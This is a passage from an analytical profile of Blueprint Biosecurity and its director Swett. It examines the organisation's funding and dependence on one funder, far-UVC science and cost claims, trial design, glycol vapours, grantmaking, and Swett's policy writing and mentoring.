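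Blueprint took in about $2.58 million in 2023 and $1.83 million in 2024, or $4.41 million in all. Open Philanthropy's known grants come to $1.85 million, about 42% of that total, if the doubtful $900,000 is included, and about 22% if it is not. Other donors, or Open Philanthropy grants missing from the list, must account for much of the rest. Longterm Wiki's figures for those years therefore do not support its description of Blueprint as funded "primarily" by Open Philanthropy.

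By the end of 2024, Blueprint needed new money. It had spent $3.10 million that year, well above its income, and its assets had fallen from $2.04 million to about $820,000, enough for roughly three months at the same rate of spending. When it announced a five-year far-UVC research programme in March 2025, it had no funder for work on that scale.

The awards reported for 2025 total $16,754,990, almost four times Blueprint's income in its first two years combined. About 42% is for regranting to other organisations, which leaves $9,642,000 for Blueprint's own work and the lobbying arm. The general support alone is $3.2 million a year, slightly more than Blueprint's total spending in 2024. No award for 2026 has been found.

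### Depending on one funder

If these figures are right, Blueprint now depends heavily on Coefficient Giving. The most direct risk is that the funder withdraws its support. Few donors could replace several million dollars a year at short notice, and laboratories that receive Blueprint's regrants would be affected too.

In its 2026 call for biosecurity proposals, Coefficient Giving cited rapid progress in AI and biotechnology and asked for work that would prevent engineered biological threats or improve the response if prevention fails. Clean air and respirators fit the second aim well. But Swett also wants far-UVC to reduce colds and flu, and a funder worried mainly about engineered pandemics might not pay for that indefinitely.

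Dependence also makes outside approval harder to interpret, because praise between organisations that share a funder is not fully independent. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists grants of $4.6 million to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense in 2025 and $6.53 million to the Council on Strategic Risks, where Swett was once a fellow. Open Philanthropy had also supported altLabs and the Johns Hopkins fellowship programme. Sharing a funder is not improper, and it is hard to avoid in a small field with few large donors.

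Blueprint still has good reasons to accept the money. General support lets it choose its own projects, and two years of support lets Swett hire people for longer than a single study. The Founders Pledge recommendation is also a partly separate judgement of Blueprint. Its evaluators interviewed biosecurity experts, who stressed Blueprint's focus on catastrophic pandemics and its ability to shape policy discussions, and concluded that Blueprint could make good use of more funding. They reached that conclusion before the 2025 awards, so it does not show whether Blueprint can spend several times as much equally well.

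Swett does not seem to have publicly addressed Blueprint's dependence on philanthropy. He expects commercial buyers, insurers and governments to take over much of the cost of far-UVC as the evidence improves, which implies that the dependence should be temporary. But research and advocacy are harder to sell than lamps, so Blueprint itself may need philanthropy for much longer than the technology does.

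## Swett's work as director: clean air, research grants and public argument

Swett made his fullest case for Blueprint's work in a May 2025 interview with Patrick McKenzie, which was mostly about far-UVC. McKenzie was already enthusiastic about the technology and did not question most of Swett's figures, so they need checking.

### How far-UVC works

Ultraviolet light inactivates germs mainly by damaging their genetic material. Lamps that emit light at about 254 nanometres have done this for decades, but they can hurt skin and eyes, so installers have to point them away from people. Far-UVC lamps use a shorter wavelength, usually 222 nanometres, which proteins absorb strongly. As Swett explained to McKenzie, skin is full of proteins, so the light should not get through the outer layers to vulnerable DNA. A virus or bacterium is so small that the light still reaches its genetic material.

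A ceiling lamp can therefore disinfect the air between two people while they talk. It is also silent, whereas a room full of portable air cleaners can be hard to talk over.

Swett said the available data showed no significant short-term or long-term harm to skin or eyes. He cited mice exposed for eight hours a day for over a year, researchers who exposed themselves to far more than the daily guidelines allow, and studies of people going about their normal day. A year is a long time for a mouse, but the mouse results can't show what decades of exposure would do to people, including those with skin conditions. Swett wants long-term studies of a wider range of people.

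He did not mention air chemistry. Far-UVC turns some of the oxygen in a room into ozone, an irritant that reacts with other chemicals in the air, so safety depends partly on ventilation. He was probably not trying to hide the problem, since McKenzie had asked only about eyes and Blueprint was already funding research on indoor air chemistry in 2024.

### Why clean air came last

Swett argues that air was left out of the sanitary revolution by historical accident. Nineteenth-century reformers cleaned up water partly because they believed in miasma, the theory that bad smells cause disease. After germ theory replaced it, doctors came to treat any talk of airborne infection as a return to miasma theory. William and Mildred Wells produced strong evidence of airborne spread around the 1930s. By the 1940s researchers were testing ultraviolet lamps, disinfectant vapours and oiled floors that held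 down dust.

Then the field nearly died out. Some of the wartime research became secret, and penicillin arrived. Showing that a pill had cured a patient was much easier than showing that a lamp had kept a roomful of people healthy. Vaccines against polio and measles drew more researchers away. By Swett's account, a handful of people, including Ed Nardell, kept the work going until COVID-19 revived interest.

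Swett's explanation for why people put up with colds and flu is that people in rich countries rarely lose a sibling to infection any more and think of a cold as a normal part of life. Penicillin doesn't explain it, because antibiotics do not treat colds or flu.

Swett had compared clean air with fire safety two years before the interview. In *What if There Was Never a Pandemic Again?*, Pannu and Swett (2023) pointed out that Americans still design every modern building with fire in mind, although no city has burned down for over a generation. Swett added in the interview that early fire insurers refused to cover houses with wooden chimneys, charged more for risky buildings and took an interest in fire brigades because they were paying for the losses.

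The comparison is weakest here because a health insurer, unlike a fire insurer, rarely knows where the loss happened. It pays the same wherever a customer caught flu, so it has little reason to reward one restaurant for installing lamps. Swett seems aware of this, because he expects early sales in places where the buyer also bears the cost of illness. Hospitals are one example, and companies that pay their own staff's medical bills may be another. Many schools also lose state funding when pupils are absent.

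Swett would also put lamps where infection is most likely. People breathe harder in gyms, which can raise the risk more than tenfold, and they give off more particles when they talk loudly. Noisy restaurants are a pet peeve of his for this reason, and he thinks turning down the music could reduce infections too.

### Checking the numbers

Swett says one lamp costs between a hundred and a few thousand dollars, and protecting a typical classroom costs a little over $1,000 a year, including installation and electricity. For a class of 30 that is about $35 a child, close to the $30 he gives. He thinks the cost could fall tenfold, since there are probably only tens of thousands of far-UVC lamps in the world and manufacturers expect steep price cuts. That forecast comes from people who sell lamps, but prices do seem to be at the lower end of his range. In 2026 McKenzie interviewed the makers of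 one lamp, Aerolamp. The Cognitive Revolution repeated that episode as *Let There Be Germicidal Light*, which advertises a $500 fixture.

The Institute for Progress's *The Triple Rapid Framework for Pandemic Diagnostics* (2024) puts the US cost of respiratory disease at more than $100 billion a year in lost work and medical bills, or roughly $300 per person. At $35 per child, the classroom lamps would pay for themselves if they prevented about 12% of that average cost. This is plausible, but children also get infected outside the classroom, and no large far-UVC trial has yet shown a reduction of that size. The cost-benefit studies that Swett cites, some with returns of tens or hundreds of dollars per dollar spent, have to assume such a reduction.

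Swett also puts the risk of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 at 2 to 3% a year, or 30% a decade. The decade figure is a little high. The chance of avoiding such a pandemic for ten years is 0.98 or 0.97 to the tenth power, which leaves a risk of 18 to 26%. Swett seems to have multiplied the top of his range by ten.

His claim that the average yearly cost of pandemics "far dominates everything else" matters more. Two to three percent of the Bipartisan Commission's $16 trillion figure for COVID-19 is $320 billion to $480 billion a year. If ordinary respiratory disease costs $100 billion a year, pandemics cost three to five times as much, and "far" is fair. But Swett's own figure for ordinary disease is "low hundreds of billions". At $200 billion the ratio is only 1.6 to 2.4, and at $300 billion it is 1.1 to 1.6.

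Pandemics probably cost more on average, but not overwhelmingly more on Swett's numbers. Estimates as large as $16 trillion also usually include a value for lives lost, which the $100 billion figure does not, so a like-for-like comparison would narrow the gap further. But a pandemic much worse than COVID-19 would widen it.

Another reason to keep the two benefits apart is that they require different cuts in transmission. An outbreak shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If the starting number is 1.1, as it might be in a mild flu season, cutting transmission by about 9% is enough. If it is 3, the cut has to be 67%, and for measles, where it is at least 12, about 92%. Lamps in some schools and restaurants could therefore reduce flu substantially but still fail to stop a pandemic. In their 2023 essay, Pannu and Swett called for technology that could stop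 a disease as contagious as measles and was cheap enough for all the places where people gather.

### What a trial has to measure

Swett wants a large cluster randomised trial, which would randomly assign whole rooms or buildings to have working lamps or not. Randomising individuals makes no sense because everyone in a room breathes the same air. He credits his colleague Richard Williamson with stressing this difference between treating a person and treating a place.

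Randomizing by classroom makes the trial much bigger. Classmates infect each other, so 30 children in one room provide less information than 30 children in 30 rooms. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of people in each cluster and *r* is the correlation between their results. With classes of 30 and a modest correlation of 0.05, the trial needs 2.45 times as many children.

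The other difficulty is that people also catch infections elsewhere. Swett told McKenzie that early studies of ultraviolet lamps in schools found a clear benefit among fairly well-off children, who did most of their mixing at school. When researchers repeated the work with poorer children, who rode crowded buses and lived in crowded housing, the benefit largely disappeared from the results, though the lamps may have worked just as well.

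Suppose, for illustration, that lamps halve the infections children catch in class. If 40% of all their infections happen there, the total falls by 20%. If only 10% do, the total falls by 5%, and a trial needs about 16 times as many children to detect the change, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. The actual reduction may be even smaller, since a child who avoids a virus at school can catch it at home the following week.

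A trial in a boarding school or care home would have the best chance of finding an effect, but its results would overstate how much lamps can help people who move around more. McKenzie thought society would eventually have to estimate the effect in shopping malls and subway stations by extrapolating from rooms where researchers know who was present, and Swett agreed.

Researchers also have to choose which outcomes to measure. Swett favours those that buyers already care about, such as school absences. In *Request for feedback on FIR EOI far-UVC protocol*, an applicant to Blueprint's Far-UVC for Infection Reduction programme planned to rely mainly on nasal swabs. Swabs can identify the virus and detect infections without symptoms, whereas children miss school for many reasons other than infection. But fewer positive swabs may not persuade a headteacher to pay for far-UVC, so a good trial would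 probably collect both swabs and absence records.

In its introduction to the Aerolamp episode, The Cognitive Revolution mentions preliminary results from a South African trial but says evidence of practical value is "still coming in".

### The far-UVC report and its critics

Blueprint's far-UVC report, already available as a preprint when Swett spoke to McKenzie, sets out the research that Swett says cautious buyers will want. Williamson was its lead author and wrote the essay introducing it, Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC*. His diagnosis is close to Swett's but puts more weight on coordination. Besides the free-rider problem that deters manufacturers from paying for trials, he points to academics who work separately instead of towards a common goal. He also sees no clear precedent for how a technology like this wins public trust. Pandora Report's *Lighting The Way* (2025),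 a favourable commentary on the report, describes a "vital role" for far-UVC in controlling infection in healthcare, while acknowledging that scientific, regulatory and logistical work remained.

Another disagreement is about whether far-UVC deserves so much attention compared with older lamps. In *Are far-UVC interventions overhyped?*, Founders Pledge, which also recommends Blueprint to donors, argued that funders should support germicidal light of any wavelength. It was unsure whether far-UVC was more cost-effective than conventional lamps in many settings. Installers can mount conventional lamps high on a wall so that they light only the air above people's heads, and normal air movement carries germs up into the beam. How well each type works depends on the size of the room, where the lamps go and how well the air mixes. It also depends heavily on distance, because light from a small source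 falls to a quarter of its strength when the distance doubles.

A contributor to a far-UVC report by two other nonprofits, 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities, replied that funders could have good reasons to focus on far-UVC without dismissing conventional lamps. Another comment cited far-UVC's distinct physical effects and its commercial development.

Founders Pledge has the better case on what to install now, at least in rooms with high ceilings, because conventional lamps have a much longer record. But that isn't a reason to split research money evenly. New studies of far-UVC may be worth more, because the technology is less certain and could clean the air right between two people, which the older lamps cannot do. Swett's position is also broader than the criticism might suggest. He recommended ventilation and portable air cleaners to McKenzie as well, and the projects he now supervises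 include germicidal ultraviolet in general.

### Respirators and glycol vapours

Swett has given Blueprint's other programmes less public attention. Blueprint published a supplementary report on protective equipment, *Towards a Theory of Pandemic-Proof PPE*, in January 2025.

Blueprint has looked at the vapours of three glycols: propylene glycol, dipropylene glycol and triethylene glycol. Longterm Wiki summarises the main findings. In laboratory studies the vapours reduced pathogens more than a thousandfold in an hour, and a healthcare study from 1941–1944 found 90% fewer infections in treated wards. The US Environmental Protection Agency found no significant evidence of harm to health at the concentrations needed.

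Glycol vapour would cost an estimated 10 to 50 cents a day for a room of 1,000 square feet, about the size of a classroom, or $10 to $50 for a hundred days of a pandemic. This is much cheaper than far-UVC, which helps explain Blueprint's interest in glycols for emergencies. The evidence from people is weaker. A study of wartime hospital wards is a good reason to run a modern trial, but not enough to recommend using the vapour in every school.

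### The grants Blueprint awards

Blueprint's early research grants were small. Longterm Wiki lists grants of $40,000 to Columbia University and $25,000 to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In October 2025, Blueprint made about $1 million in far-UVC awards, called EXHALE, which was roughly a seventh of the regranting money it received that year.

One award went to Josh Santarpia's team at the University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC). According to UNMC's *Josh Santarpia, PhD, announced as EXHALE award recipient* (2025), Blueprint chose the teams through a competitive review to gather the evidence needed to judge whether far-UVC was suitable for schools, hospitals and public spaces. James Montavon, Blueprint's far-UVC deputy director, said the purpose was to produce the data "needed to deploy far-UVC broadly", which seems to assume that the results will support deployment.

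The first results were due in mid-2026. None seem to have come out by early December, so it is too soon to judge the awards. Research often runs late, and a delay of a few months is weak evidence about the findings. But Blueprint funds the research and also advocates the technology, so it should publish the results promptly even if they are disappointing.

In 2026 Blueprint offered up to $5 million for work on detecting biological threats without knowing in advance what they are. The main tool is metagenomic sequencing, which the Apollo Program had also favoured. This is a change of direction for Blueprint, which had concentrated on suppressing germs, and it returns Swett to the problem behind his doctorate and altLabs' diagnostics work. Detection complements the earlier work, because glycol vapours and stockpiled respirators are of little use until somebody notices that an emergency has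 begun.

SecureBio Detection, a group that works on finding new pathogens through sequencing, helped develop Blueprint Biosecurity's *Pathogen Agnostic Biothreat Detection RFP* and may also supply reviewers. In a small field this may be the only way to get expert advice, but it gives one group influence over both the questions and the judging. The RFP requires outside reviewers to sign nondisclosure agreements and stand aside where they have a conflict of interest, and it leaves the final decisions to Blueprint alone. These rules are sensible, but they can't do much about any bias in how the RFP defines the problem.

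### Op-eds and policy papers

Swett has usually written for the public with co-authors. In a New York Times essay on 28 May 2023, he and Jassi Pannu, then a doctor in training at Stanford, argued that soap, toilets and clean tap water prevent outbreaks even when nobody has identified the germ, and that the same approach to air could make COVID-19 the last pandemic. They doubted that bringing old filtration systems up to current standards would be enough, and suggested light bulbs that also emit safe germ-killing wavelengths. They did not use the term far-UVC, but they were clearly describing it, so Swett was promoting the technology by the year he founded Blueprint.

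The newspaper described Swett as an adviser to Open Philanthropy on biosecurity and did not mention Blueprint. Open Philanthropy gave Blueprint its first known grant the same year. Nothing suggests that Swett had a say in the decision, but the funder already knew him when he asked for money.

Swett is also a non-resident senior fellow at the Institute for Progress. His newer profile there lists three publications under his name, but the listing alone does not show that he wrote them. The hardest to connect to him is a reading list on the ARPA model, in which a research agency gives individual managers freedom to back risky projects.

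The Institute for Progress's *How ARPA-H's Use-Inspired Research Can Accelerate Progress in Health* (2023) is about ARPA-H, the US government's new health research agency, which had a budget of $1.5 billion that year. It summarises two articles, including *ARPA-H Should Zero In on Pandemic Prevention*, which Pannu, Janika Schmitt and Swett wrote for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology. Part of the case for ARPA-H was that existing agencies left a gap. The government's main developer of emergency vaccines and drugs had explicitly put pandemic prevention outside its remit, and products like air disinfection have no obvious route through the FDA. The summary also proposes an office to guard against misuse of the agency's research, but that proposal draws on the second article, so it can't safely be credited to Swett.

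The third publication, the November 2024 paper on rapid tests, proposes that the government should be able to deploy 10,000 one-minute home tests within ten days of detecting an outbreak. The first over-the-counter COVID-19 test took eight months to get emergency authorisation. KFF Health News' *Viewpoints* confirms that Schmitt and Swett published an opinion article on the same proposal in STAT, a health news outlet, on 12 November. Swett therefore very likely helped to write the paper too.

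Its best evidence that fast testing can work comes from Slovakia, which tested much of its population in late 2020. The share of people infected fell by about 80% after two rounds, but infected people also had to isolate and their households had to quarantine, so the drop can't be attributed to testing alone. The one-minute target is ambitious, and no existing test meets all three goals. The target is based on a literature review and interviews with more than 20 experts.

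The paper's complaint about regulation is the opposite of Swett's complaint about far-UVC. The FDA holds cheap screening tests to the same standards as tests for diagnosing patients, and one test maker, Lucira, filed for bankruptcy on the day its combined COVID-19 and flu test won approval. Lamp makers have no equivalent regulator whose approval they could show to buyers. The two positions are consistent if Swett wants a regulator that weighs benefits to the public as well as to the individual user, though he does not seem to have put it that way himself.

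### Mentoring and engineered threats

Swett also mentors researchers at MATS, an AI safety research programme. According to MATS, mentees have weekly one-hour meetings and can contact Blueprint's whole team over Slack. Projects cover nine areas, including far-UVC, glycols and respirators, as well as nasal sprays, diagnostics and biosurveillance. Applicants do not need experience in biosecurity.

Despite the setting, none of the nine areas is about AI. Swett did not bring up AI-enabled threats with McKenzie, and the New York Times essay does not mention them either. He has said a little more about engineered pathogens. He told McKenzie that the 2 to 3% annual risk leaves out any increase from people's growing ability to engineer biology. He called the dangers from state weapons programmes, laboratory leaks and bioterrorists "nontrivial" but did not estimate how much they add.
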